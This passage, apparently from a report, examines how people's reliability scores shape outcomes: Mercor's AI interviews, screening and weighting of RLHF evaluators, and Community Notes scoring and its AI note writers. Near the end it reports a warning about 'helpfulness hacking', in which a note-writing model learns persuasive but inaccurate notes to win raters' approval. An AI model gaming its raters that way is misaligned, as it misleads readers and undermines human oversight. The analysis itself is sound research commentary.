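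Pagan and colleagues use the term "adversarial" for loops in which people react strategically to decisions about them. Their examples show that these reactions can be good or bad. A student who wants a college place may study hard and become better prepared, or may practise only the admissions test. Likewise, an employee who wants a "database" tag could learn about databases or just mention them in more documents.

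### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for unequal testing is to send some questions to people chosen at random. Pagan and colleagues point out that the model loop disappears when new data don't depend on the system's decisions, and random assignment can send Omar a question whatever his score is.

Suppose the system chooses between Nadia and Omar at random for 10% of questions, so the lower-ranked person gets 5% of all questions. If Nadia is right 90% of the time and Omar 60%, the company gets 1.5 fewer correct answers per hundred questions than if Nadia answered them all. If their accuracies are reversed, Omar will typically need about three more questions to overtake her under the cautious formula, and he should get them within the next 60 or so. After that, the company gets nearly 30 more correct answers per hundred. EigenTrust's 10% chance for newcomers, described earlier,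 is based on the same trade-off.

Where even a few extra mistakes are unacceptable, as they might be with a payment database, the owner could instead ask both people and act only on the higher-ranked person's answer, though this takes up Omar's time. In either case, somebody has to find out later who was right. Assigning questions at random also makes the comparison fairer, because otherwise the top-ranked person may get all the hardest ones and look worse than they are.

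Random assignment doesn't stop a score from swaying ratings, but a platform can do so by hiding the score until people have given their judgments. The Music Lab visitors who saw no download counts produced less extreme and more repeatable results. But hiding the score also withholds the information a recommender is supposed to provide from readers who need an answer today. A forum could avoid this by showing scores to readers and hiding them from anyone about to vote, although regular members would still recognise well-known names.

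Hiding scores protects the evidence about who is good, but it may also make teams that discuss their decisions slower to act on that evidence. In the experiment by Hertz and colleagues described earlier, pairs who first decided privately gave the weaker partner too much credit.

Letting old results expire helps when people's skills change, as they did in the scatter-plot experiment, but it leaves less evidence about each person. If two people are both right 70% of the time, their scores typically differ by about 3 points when each covers 400 answers and by about 13 points when each covers only the last 25. In simulations by Almaatouq and colleagues, groups that quickly changed whom they followed did well when conditions changed often, while slower groups eventually made smaller errors when conditions were stable.

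Expiry alone wouldn't get Omar chosen. Once his wrong answer expired, the cautious formula would give him 50%, the score of someone who has never answered anything. Nadia would still have about 70%, because she answers questions all the time, so the system would keep choosing her. Expiry can even favour people already in demand, as when the 90-day limit in People Skills hid engineer B's database rescue.

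Scoring people separately in each subject prevents a programmer who earned points on Apple questions from looking like an authority on Android, but it again leaves a thinner record behind each score. Someone who has answered 200 questions across ten subjects has only about 20 in each, so the typical error in a score near 70% rises from about 3 percentage points to 10. That person also has a first answer in each of the ten subjects, and an unlucky one can shut them out of that subject. A system could compromise by starting with a person's record in related subjects and giving it less weight as answers in the new subject come in.

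None of these measures fully makes up for the practice that lower-ranked people miss. Random questions give Omar a little experience, but a company that wants two specialists will have to give him regular work while he is still the weaker of the two. Scholars whom chatbots overlook in favour of highly cited ones can fall behind in the same way, since missing an invitation or job can mean missing a chance to do better work.

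### The right to contest a score

EU data protection law restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where such decisions are allowed, the person can usually ask for a human to step in and can contest the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it when deciding whether to sign a contract.

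The same reasoning might cover a platform that calculates reliability scores if its clients rely on them to decide who gets paid work. A list of colleagues to ask about databases probably affects no one enough to qualify.

The EU's AI Act adds rules for employers. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists tools for managing workers among the high-risk uses, and the law includes systems that evaluate workers' performance or allocate tasks based on their behaviour. The main obligations for these systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment passed that July postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline now gives the date as 2 December 2027.

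Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision that seriously affects them, even if a human makes the final choice. According to the law firm Steptoe, the amendment delays only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which would mean Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the delayed sections include the rules that define high-risk systems, so it isn't clear that a worker can use the right before December 2027.

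Omar could at least learn from an explanation that his score is based on a single question. That would give him good grounds to object, but the company would still have to send him more questions to find out how good he is.

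## How people are chosen and weighted to judge AI outputs

Omar's score determined whether colleagues asked him about databases. When evaluators are scored, their scores also affect what an AI model learns. Ines, the evaluator in the earlier example who knew that her colleagues' database manual was out of date, could be scored when a company recruits her, tests her, or decides whether to offer her more work, and when a developer decides how much her judgments should count.

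### Recruitment by an AI interviewer

Mercor, a San Francisco company, recruits professionals to write and grade training material for AI developers. It hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, according to the Fortune article *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* (Angelo, 2026). The contractors grade AI work such as legal briefs and financial memos against detailed rubrics, which list what a good answer should contain.

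According to Mercor, its AI interviewer asks questions specific to the role, transcribes the answers and evaluates the applicant's performance. Most interviews take about 20 minutes. For one research job, the interview is only a three-minute conversation, followed by a paid test, according to Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*. Applicants can retake an interview up to three times, but hiring managers can see how many times they did. Mercor doesn't give applicants the recording or the transcript.

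Mercor's AI then combines the interview with the applicant's résumé and public profiles, such as a GitHub page, to recommend people for roles. Clients, including companies that train AI, can search for "patent lawyers in Brazil", for example, and Mercor will assess how well each person matches.

Mercor reuses an interview result whenever another role needs the same interview, so one interview can affect Ines for a long time. Mercor's *Instant Work Offers* explains that past results can also prequalify people for jobs they never applied for, so Ines may get several offers from one good interview. She can retake an interview that goes badly, whereas Omar had no way to get another question.

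It is less clear how much people check the AI's assessments. Angelo reports that Mercor staff review the AI interview. On its own pages, Mercor commits to less. It says that human reviewers *may* look at an applicant's tests, and that contractors rate how well the AI interviews and matches people, but only to improve the AI. Hiring teams make the offers. None of this shows whether a person looks at every applicant the AI scores badly.

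On Wellfound, a start-up jobs site, Mercor says it trains models that predict job performance "better than a human can". It doesn't appear to have published figures that would let anyone check this, and its index of help pages for applicants lists nothing on how accurate its scores are. It also hasn't explained what it counts as good performance or how much weight the interview gets.

Mercor earns money only when it places someone, and says it designs its models to make a suitable match more likely. A model could become very good at predicting whom clients accept without learning to identify who is right about databases.

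Prestige can also influence selection before the AI scores anyone. The research job above is open to current or recent master's students, or to people with two to three years' experience and a bachelor's degree from "a prestigious institution". The comparison described earlier, between forecasters from famous and unknown universities, would show whether this rule amounts to prestige bias.

### Evidence from other job interviews

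The best-known field experiment on AI-led interviews studied hiring for customer service, a very different job from judging AI outputs. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days.

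The AI interviews led to more hires, and since the last two figures are almost equal, the share of new hires who stayed for a month hardly changed. That is a good result for the employer, but staying in a customer service job for a month is weak evidence that someone can tell a correct database answer from a plausible but wrong one. The experiment also tested AI only as an interviewer, while Mercor's system also evaluates applicants.

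Some applicants never get a score because they abandon the application over an AI interview. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports research by the hiring platform Greenhouse in which many applicants did this. They may have found the interview unsettling, or they may have been fraudulent or not serious about the job. If the people who leave are mostly specialists with other options, Mercor loses good evaluators. But when Jabarian and Henkel offered applicants a choice, 78% picked the AI interviewer.

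### Screening by agreement

Two AI developers described opposite ways of screening evaluators in 2022. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, compares them. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and annotation is the evaluators' work.)

For InstructGPT, an early model trained on human comparisons, OpenAI's researchers checked applicants' judgments against their own. They normally rejected people who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. They also rated answers that applicants wrote to sensitive requests.

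Anthropic chose its evaluators mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the AI were. It banned a small number whose work was very poor, but did not filter evaluators by agreement. Its researchers hoped that varied data from many people would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked set.

Requiring people to agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time works well if the researchers know the subject. If the researchers are right about 95% of yes-or-no questions and Ines is right about all of them, she agrees with them 95% of the time and passes. If they are right about only 70%, she agrees with them 70% of the time and fails, while Jon passes easily if he makes the same mistakes they do.

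The rule can also reject people by bad luck. On a test with 20 yes-or-no questions, someone who agrees with the researchers 80% of the time in the long run has about a 20% chance of scoring below 75%.

Companies such as Mercor now do some of this screening for AI developers. Mercor's *Assessments* describes tests of subject knowledge, judgment, writing and the ability to follow instructions. Two projects can use the same test but score and weight it differently. It doesn't give pass marks or explain whether applicants have to agree with the client's own staff, and Mercor's support staff don't release scores. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Mercor's screening is closer to OpenAI's approach in 2022 or to Anthropic's.

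### Screening by consistency

A platform can also check whether each person's ratings are consistent. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Position*, using two existing collections of ratings. In one, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests meant the same thing in different words, and in 16.7% of cases a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. In the other collection, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

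Removing highly inconsistent evaluators reduces noise, but it also changes the results. It reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. The less consistent half of the evaluators gave harm ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many inconsistent answers don't express a real opinion, which seems right for the greetings. But part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the scale, because someone who gives almost everything 100 is both very strict and consistent. The researchers leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

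Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. Jon and Kim could pass every repeated question by giving the same wrong answer from their manual each time. A platform that wants to check consistency still has to repeat questions, because age, politics, personality and other traits explained almost none of the differences in how consistent people were.

### Keeping access to work

If Ines's work on a project is late or poor, Mercor may give her a trial period with specific targets and end her contract if she doesn't improve. If a project ends for reasons unrelated to her work, her standing doesn't change. Mercor also states that a human reviewer, never an automatic rule, decides whether to withhold pay.

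Her colleagues have some influence too. Mercor's *Peer Endorsements* explains that people who worked on the same project can anonymously give one another tags such as "Knowledgeable" or "Dependable". The tags aren't formally part of anyone's assessment, but they help match people to later work. A "Knowledgeable" tag shows how credible colleagues find someone, and they can be wrong, as the bushfire groups were about their female experts. Jon and Kim might well consider each other more knowledgeable than Ines because she keeps disagreeing with them.

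Good evaluators can also lose work for reasons unrelated to their judgment. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, follows a writer it calls Katya. After an interview with Mercor's AI, she joined several hundred people who were writing questions for a chatbot, along with ideal answers and grading criteria. The project stopped two days later, and a manager then announced that it was cancelled. Within days Mercor offered her a different job, grading a chatbot's conversations on their tone and on how well the chatbot followed instructions. Training started on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed the contract.

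On the first project, managers never told Katya whose AI she was training and referred only to "the client". OpenAI's screening rewarded evaluators for judging as the developer would, which is harder when they don't know who the developer is.

### Weight in the reward model

Developers can give evaluators different amounts of influence even after accepting all their work. Liu and colleagues describe a version of the reward model's formula with an extra number, β, for each evaluator:

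P(evaluator prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r₁ − r₂))

The scores r₁ and r₂ represent a preference that all evaluators supposedly share, and β measures how closely one person's choices follow it. A β of 1 gives the standard formula. If answer 1 is one point better, someone with a β of 0 chooses it half the time and someone with a β of 3 chooses it 95% of the time. A person with a negative β tends to choose the worse answer. Doubling every β and halving every score would give the same predictions, so the developer has to fix the scale, for example by setting the average β to 1.

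Suppose a user asks how to upgrade a database. Answer 1 warns that the method in the old manual no longer works, while answer 2 recommends that method. Ines prefers answer 1, and Jon and Kim prefer answer 2. The table shows the scores that best fit these three choices. The average is not rescaled, which makes the scores easier to compare.

| Ines's β | Jon's and Kim's β | What the reward model learns |
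|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 each | Answer 2 is better by 0.69 points |
| 2 | 1 each | The answers are equally good |
| 3 | 1 each | Answer 1 is better by 0.19 points |

The answer whose supporters have the larger total β gets the higher score. This is the weighted vote from earlier, because in this model the logarithm of a person's odds of choosing the better answer is β times the difference in scores. Training pushes the main model towards recommending the outdated method with the weights in the first row, and towards warning against it with those in the last row.

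The developer usually has to estimate β from the choices themselves, so Jon and Kim can get the high values and Ines the low one, as happened with the Dawid and Skene method.

A single β also assumes that a person is equally reliable on every subject. Liu and colleagues describe models in which β depends on the type of question or on the evaluator's background. Using background could help when the developer knows little about a person, but it could also give Ines less weight because of how others with a similar background have performed.

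### Weighting training examples by reliability

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use reliability differently. Their method first applies the Dawid and Skene method to estimate each evaluator's reliability and whether each comparison has a better answer or is a tie. It drops the ties and gives every other comparison a weight:

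s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½ × (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

Here P is one answer's share of the total reliability of everyone who chose a side. The number s is 0 when the two sides are equally reliable in total and 1 when everyone agrees. The function tanh rises and then levels off, and λ sets how strongly the weight depends on s. With λ = 1, an even split gets a weight of 0.50 and a unanimous comparison gets 0.88. The weight multiplies the comparison's effect on training.

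If Ines has a reliability of 0.9 and Jon and Kim have 0.6 each, there is an 80% chance that Ines is right, ignoring ties, so the method trains the model to prefer answer 1, her choice. But her share of the total reliability is 0.9/2.1, or 43%, which makes s about 0.015 and the weight 0.51. The comparison therefore counts a little more than half as much as a unanimous one. An ordinary majority vote would have trained the model to prefer the other answer, at full weight.

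Huang and colleagues tried the method with two small models, three training techniques and two collections of human comparisons. The method raised 32 of 36 test scores, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount. To find out which parts of the method helped, they trained several versions of Llama 3 with direct preference optimization and measured how often each version's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model on difficult requests.

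| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary combined votes | 43.7% |
| Ordinary votes, without the least confident judgments | 45.2% |
| Full method | 46.6% |
| Full method without the weights | 45.4% |
| Full method without the reliability estimates | 42.5% |

The reliability estimates mattered most, and the weights added 1.2 points. Some of the benefit may come from dropping disputed comparisons, because the method classed 29% of this collection as ties, compared with 12% for ordinary combined votes. Just removing the judgments that evaluators felt least confident about gave about half of the full improvement.

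Some of the larger gains only make up for training that had made the model worse. On the second collection, one technique cut Llama 3's win rate on an easier test from 31.6% to 12.3%, and adding the new method brought it back only to 25.6%.

That collection also didn't record who made each judgment. Huang and colleagues used the position of each label in the data as a stand-in, so one "evaluator" could be many different people. The gains there may show that the method handles noisy data well, but they aren't evidence that weighting people by reliability helps. The first collection did identify its 227 evaluators. Those with very low reliability scores had mostly judged few items, so a newcomer could lose influence for lack of evidence about their reliability.

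An AI model also picked the winners in these tests, so the results are good evidence that the trained models write answers another AI prefers, but much weaker evidence that the method found the evaluators who were right.

### What a reliability score can mean

Everything so far assumes that there is a correct judgment for Ines to match. Coyne argues that whether there is one depends on why the developer is asking her, and distinguishes three roles. Evaluators can extend the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, so that their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the developer disagrees.

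| What the developer wants | Whom to choose | What filtering by agreement does |
|---|---|---|
| Its own view, applied to more cases | People who judge as it would | Finds suitable people |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Can help, unless people share mistakes |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Hides real disagreement |
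| A decision by the public | A random or representative sample | Removes people who should have a vote |

OpenAI's researchers said openly in 2022 that they wanted the first of these, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences". It was therefore sensible to choose people who agreed with them. Coyne thinks this role suits questions of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral. If Ines prefers a neutral tone and the developer wants an excited one, the developer can overrule her without making a factual mistake.

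On questions of fact, such as whether a medicine's dose is correct, agreement can be a useful sign, within the limits described earlier. If the developer wants the truth, Coyne's argument implies that it should choose evaluators for their knowledge, even if they often disagree with its researchers.

Agreement with the majority is a poor test of raters when the goal is to learn what a community thinks. Suppose 30 out of 100 people find it offensive for a chatbot to repeat a word from a popular song. If a developer removes half of those 30 for disagreeing with the majority, it will find that 15 out of 85, or 18%, are offended instead of 30%, even though the people it removed reported their views accurately.

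Filtering out evaluators does the most damage when they are supposed to decide how the AI should behave. Coyne's example is whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to take a position. The question has a factual answer, but Coyne argues that the public should have a say in whether the chatbot gives it. Suppose 60 of 100 randomly chosen people want it to decline and 40 want it to answer. If the developer wants it to answer and removes 30 of the 60 for disagreeing with its staff, the vote becomes 40 to 30 in favour of answering.

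The developer could then present its own preference as the public's decision. Coyne warns that this can make the developer seem less responsible for a model's harmful outputs, even though it kept control.

The β model can have a similar effect without removing anyone. If most evaluators share one set of values, the model fits its scores mainly to their choices. People with other values then seem to follow the "shared" preference badly and get a low or negative β. Liu and colleagues mention models that avoid treating different values as mistakes by giving individuals or groups their own scores, but the developer still has to decide how to combine these scores.

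It is harder to decide whether a panel with authority should exclude people who give inconsistent answers. People don't lose their vote in an election for changing their answers, which is a reason to keep them on the panel. But Ghafouri and colleagues could reply that an answer with no opinion behind it doesn't represent anyone. Giving people more information and time before they vote might help with both concerns, although it would cost more than filtering.

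Coyne argues that evaluators can have authority over the company that hires them, just as independent agencies can have power over the governments that create them. However, laws usually protect such agencies, whereas Katya's client could end her project within days. A developer that wanted its evaluators' decisions to bind it would have to give up some of that control.

Evaluators also need to know which role they have. OpenAI's 2022 instructions asked them to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that this doesn't tell them whether to apply company policy, their own standards or those of their community. Ghafouri and colleagues note that even "helpful" can mean informative to one person and emotionally supportive to another. Two careful people may then disagree because they interpreted the instructions differently, and this would lower the reliability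 score of at least one of them.

Coyne recommends a separate process for each kind of judgment, with its own evaluators, instructions and checks. This would cost more, and Coyne accepts that it leaves open how to weigh conflicting values. Ines could then have a large weight on questions about databases, but the same vote as everyone else on whether a chatbot should discuss an election. Her weight on questions of tone would depend on how well she knew the developer's taste.

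## Community Notes and its scores for contributors

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X (formerly Twitter), publishes its formulas, code and ratings, whereas Mercor and its clients keep most of their scoring rules private. Volunteers called contributors write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. X shows a note under the post only if the note scores well enough. The programme also scores the contributors, which affects whose ratings count. X now trains AI models on the results.

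Twitter started the programme in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, which at first decided by majority. In March 2022, Twitter replaced that rule with one that requires support from people with different points of view (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

### How a note gets its score

Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, give the core of the model as

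rating = μ + h + i + f × g

A Helpful rating counts as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. The general level of all ratings is μ, the rater's leniency is h, and the note's quality is i, which determines whether X shows the note. The viewpoints of the rater and the note are f and g, and their product is large when the viewpoints match.

The system chooses all the numbers together so that the predicted ratings come as close as possible to the real ones, without being given anyone's political leaning. People who often disagree end up with viewpoints of opposite sign. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that negative values correspond closely to left-leaning raters and positive values to right-leaning ones.

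A note with an i of at least 0.4 becomes "Helpful", and X shows it. A note with an i below −0.05 becomes "Not Helpful". Notes in between stay at "Needs More Ratings", and the public doesn't see them.

Suppose μ is 0.3 and four raters, none of them especially lenient or strict, judge two notes.

| | Viewpoint | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lara | −1 | Helpful | Helpful |
| Leo | −1 | Helpful | Helpful |
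| Liv | −1 | Helpful | Not Helpful |
| Ravi | +1 | Not Helpful | Helpful |
| Share of Helpful ratings | | 75% | 75% |
| Quality (i) | | 0.20 | 0.53 |

The left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and Ravi has a viewpoint of +1. On Note 1, the three left-leaning ratings are 0.7 above the general level and Ravi's is 0.3 below it. An i of 0.2 and a g of −0.5 fit these ratings exactly, since 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3. The model attributes most of the note's support to its viewpoint, so X doesn't show it. On Note 2, the left-leaning ratings average 0.37 above the general level and Ravi's is 0.7 above it. Here i is the midpoint between the two sides, 0.53, so X shows the note. A majority vote would have treated the two notes alike.

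A rater's leniency also affects a note's score. If Ravi approved of notes so readily that his h was 0.3, his support for Note 2 would be weaker evidence, and the note's score would fall to 0.38, just below the threshold.

The real system estimates everyone's leniency and viewpoint at the same time. It also pulls all the numbers towards zero, so notes with few ratings tend to score low. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a note effectively needs ten ratings to become Helpful. Community Notes also runs several versions of the model on different parts of the data and reconciles the results.

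The score measures whether both sides find a note credible, and no step in this process checks the note's facts. Agreement between the sides is good evidence of accuracy when each side's mistakes come from its own politics, because the two sides are then unlikely to make the same mistake. A false claim that both sides believe could still get a high score.

### How contributors get theirs

The system scores notes twice, and the second round leaves out contributors with poor records. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores* gives the rules as they stood in 2024. A rater's score is

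(m − 10a) / v

where v is the number of "valid" ratings the person has made and m is how many of them matched the note's final status. The penalty a counts notes the person rated Helpful although other raters overwhelmingly tagged them as harassment or abuse. A rating is normally valid only if the person made it within 48 hours of the note's creation and before the note got its first verdict, so nobody can improve their score by copying known outcomes. Notes that never get a verdict don't count.

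Anyone who scores below 0.66 drops out of the second round. If 14 of Leo's 20 valid ratings matched, he scores 0.70 and stays in. A single Helpful rating on an abusive note would cut his score to 0.20.

People who write notes must pass two more tests. Their notes must have an average quality of at least 0.05, and the share that became Helpful must be at least five times the share that became Not Helpful. Someone with 20 notes, of which four became Helpful and one Not Helpful, fails the second test (20% − 5 × 5% = −5%), so the system ignores their ratings as well. Like EigenTrust, the file-sharing method described earlier, Community Notes treats skill at one task as evidence of skill at another.

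The core model gives the same influence to everyone above these cut-offs. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) argue that equal influence slows agreement and leaves the scores vulnerable to noisy or strategic raters. They propose estimating how strongly each person's ratings respond to a note's quality and giving more weight to the more responsive raters.

A separate score, Rating Impact, controls who can write notes. Twitter introduced it in 2022, explaining in *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process, more visible notes* that new contributors start at zero and can write notes once they reach five. Social Media Today quotes the rule that the score rises when someone's early rating matches the status a note later reaches, and falls when the rating is the opposite of that status. Writers lose the right to submit notes if at least three of their latest five received Not Helpful status.

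### Where it pays to predict the outcome

Suppose Ravi finds a note helpful but thinks any verdict it gets has an 80% chance of being Not Helpful. An honest rating would probably lower his score, and a dishonest one would probably raise it. He could also skip the note and look for an easier one.

The viewpoint term limits this incentive. Ravi's lone objection to Note 1 doesn't lower his score, because the note's score of 0.20 leaves it without a verdict. Liv's score does fall on Note 2, where both sides mostly approved. Contributors can therefore disagree with the other side without lowering their scores, unless the verdict has support from both sides. This is useful protection for a political minority, but it wouldn't help someone like Ines, who was right when everyone else had learned the same mistake.

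Alimohammadi and colleagues looked for signs that people had started to conform after Twitter introduced Rating Impact in September 2022. Raters in the smaller viewpoint group fell from 41.6% to 36.2% of the total, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active both before and after the change, the correlation between ratings and how well a note matched the rater's viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes also fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

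Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity. But ratings would also depend less on viewpoint if people had begun to judge notes more fairly, which is the programme's aim. Twitter relaxed its definition of Helpful at around the same time, and Elon Musk bought the company that October, so a comparison of before and after can't isolate the effect of the score. The move away from controversial notes is harder to explain by fairer judgement, though these other changes could also have contributed to it.

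The proposed replacement would weight people by how predictable their ratings are, given their leniency and viewpoint, so someone who consistently disagrees with the majority could keep their influence. It reduced the median error in predicting the following week's ratings by 28%, but the mean error by only 6%. Better predictions of how people will rate a note don't show that the method would identify more of the accurate notes.

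### AI systems that write notes

In June 2025, a group that included X employees proposed that both people and AI systems write notes but only people rate them (Li, De and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*). X admitted the first AI writer that September. Outside developers can enrol their own AI writers, and X labels their notes as AI-generated.

An AI writer must first pass automatic checks on its 50 latest notes, such as having working links in at least 95% of them. Its daily limit then depends on its hit rate, which is its Helpful notes minus its Not Helpful ones, as a share of all its recent notes that count. A system with 15 Helpful and 5 Not Helpful notes out of 100 has a hit rate of 10% and may submit 50 notes a day. At a hit rate of 20%, the limit is 500. Human ratings determine both which AI notes appear and how many more each AI can propose.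 Of 65 accounts that had started the process by June 2026, 32 had published a note for rating and 19 were still active.

Li and colleagues also proposed training AI writers on the ratings, a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how raters with different viewpoints would judge a draft. The system would combine these predictions into an expected i, which would be the draft's score in training. They warn that training on this score alone would produce bland, inoffensive notes, and suggest also rewarding new approaches.

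X already does something similar. Its own AI writer, the Community Writer, drafts notes with two versions of Grok, one of which X trained further on data about what contributors had found helpful. Another customised version of Grok predicts whether raters will accept a draft, and a simpler model deletes notes that seem likely to fail based on their first ratings. The 0.66 cut-off affects which notes become Helpful, and therefore what these models learn. Miller and colleagues describe the training only in general terms, so it isn't clear how closely it follows the 2025 proposal.

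| Feature | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI systems write notes and people rate them | In operation since September 2025 |
| Grok drafts a note and revises it using people's suggestions | In operation since February 2026 |
| Training a note writer on community data | In operation in X's own writer |
| Training on predicted ratings from a varied, simulated panel | Proposed |
| AI systems debating a note to help people rate it | Proposed |
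| Graded weights for raters who pass the cut-offs | Proposed |

### Accuracy, speed and coverage

The best-known accuracy figure comes from a 2024 study that Miller and colleagues cite. In it, Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. The result is strong, but it covers one subject and predates AI writers.

Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

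| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Became Helpful | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Became Not Helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Average quality score, using only people who rated every note on the post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The AI's success rate is lower partly because its notes usually came later. It could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so human writers usually posted their notes first and collected more ratings. When the same people rated all the notes on a post, the AI's notes scored slightly higher.

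Li and Bakker report that AI notes got better ratings across the political spectrum. On the scale from 0 to 1, the advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only 0.01 among right-leaning ones. A writer that needs support from both sides gains little from pleasing one side more. The ratings also don't show which notes were more accurate.

Speed matters because most sharing happens early. Alimohammadi and colleagues cite earlier work in which posts got about 50% fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer when it appeared after about 48 hours. In June 2026, when the Community Writer and someone else both proposed notes on a post, the Community Writer was first 60% of the time.

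The daily number of Helpful notes also rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the Helpful ones, while using 22% of the ratings. Among posts with a Helpful note, 42% had no human proposal. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, conclude that AI notes add to human ones. But some people may not have written a note because a good one was already there, in which case the AI contributed less than these figures suggest.

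Ratings are now scarce, and about 88% of notes are stuck at "Needs More Ratings", a share that has hardly changed in three years. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* points out that display rates therefore reflect both a note's quality and the number of people available to rate it. The notes that Grok revises with human help have the same problem. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes and found that suggestions made them more helpful, especially when the suggestions challenged the draft's main claim. But these notes reached Helpful status less often than those written by people or AI alone, largely because too few contributors took part.

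### Organised rating

A Helpful note can lose its status as more ratings arrive, and some people have tried to make this happen. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes* describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note Not Helpful. The note corrected an unsupported story about Jacqueline Kennedy and had become Helpful about three hours after its author proposed it. It lost that status after about 24 hours, but this doesn't prove that the campaign worked, since notes also lose their status without one. Reporters found at least twenty other such requests by this channel and a second one.

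In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested the Community Notes algorithm on simulated raters. The algorithm suppressed a substantial fraction of helpful notes and was highly sensitive to rater bias.

The rules for contributor scores offer little protection against a late campaign. Ratings made after a note becomes Helpful still count towards its status, but they normally don't affect the raters' own scores, so the Telegram subscribers didn't risk their scores by being wrong. If they had pushed the note all the way to Not Helpful within 48 hours, their ratings would have become valid for their scores and counted as correct.

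X holds back every note for at least 30 minutes after it first qualifies as Helpful, and for up to 180 minutes if a model predicts, partly from bursts of ratings, that the note will lose that status. The delay makes it harder to rush a bad note onto the site, but it can't stop a campaign that begins after the note is public.

### Facts that the two sides dispute

*Community Notes* (2025), a study of participation across languages, repeats the objection that the scoring method favours topics on which people can agree and may neglect claims that are verifiable but contentious. Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, gives an example in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026). After influencers claimed that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, the governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the story. People and AI systems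 both proposed notes, but none got enough support across viewpoints for X to show it.

DiResta still supports the general idea, because a correction that both sides accept can persuade people who distrust professional fact-checkers. The drawback is that readers can conclude very little from a missing note. The claim may be true, too few people may have rated the notes, or one side may have rejected a correct note.

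Training AI on the ratings could make the gap between agreement and accuracy matter more. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write persuasive notes that sound neutral but aren't accurate. They propose giving raters better tools, such as two AI systems that argue for and against a note. Without such help, raters would have to notice errors in notes written by a model trained to win their approval.

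### Who controls what raters see

The programme was meant to take decisions about misinformation away from the company. DiResta (2026), writing with two journalists in *Briefing*, reports that six accounts run by X wrote 55% of Helpful notes in September 2026.

Miller and colleagues reply that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as everyone else, with the same quotas, and that human raters still decide what appears. DiResta and her co-authors accept that the raters are a real check, but point out that X can use Grok and search its own posts for free, while outsiders have to pay. X's accounts generated about 240,000 drafts in June to get about 3,600 Helpful notes, and few volunteers could afford to generate that many. The accounts' success rate of about 9% was similar to that of other leading AI writers, which suggests that their dominance is due more to scale than to quality.

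Raters can reject any of these notes, but they can rate only notes that somebody has proposed, so the ratings won't show if X's models tend to overlook a certain kind of false claim. People can still write the missing notes themselves, and in June, 30% of posts with a Helpful note had no AI-proposed note.

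## How the choice of evaluators can steer a model

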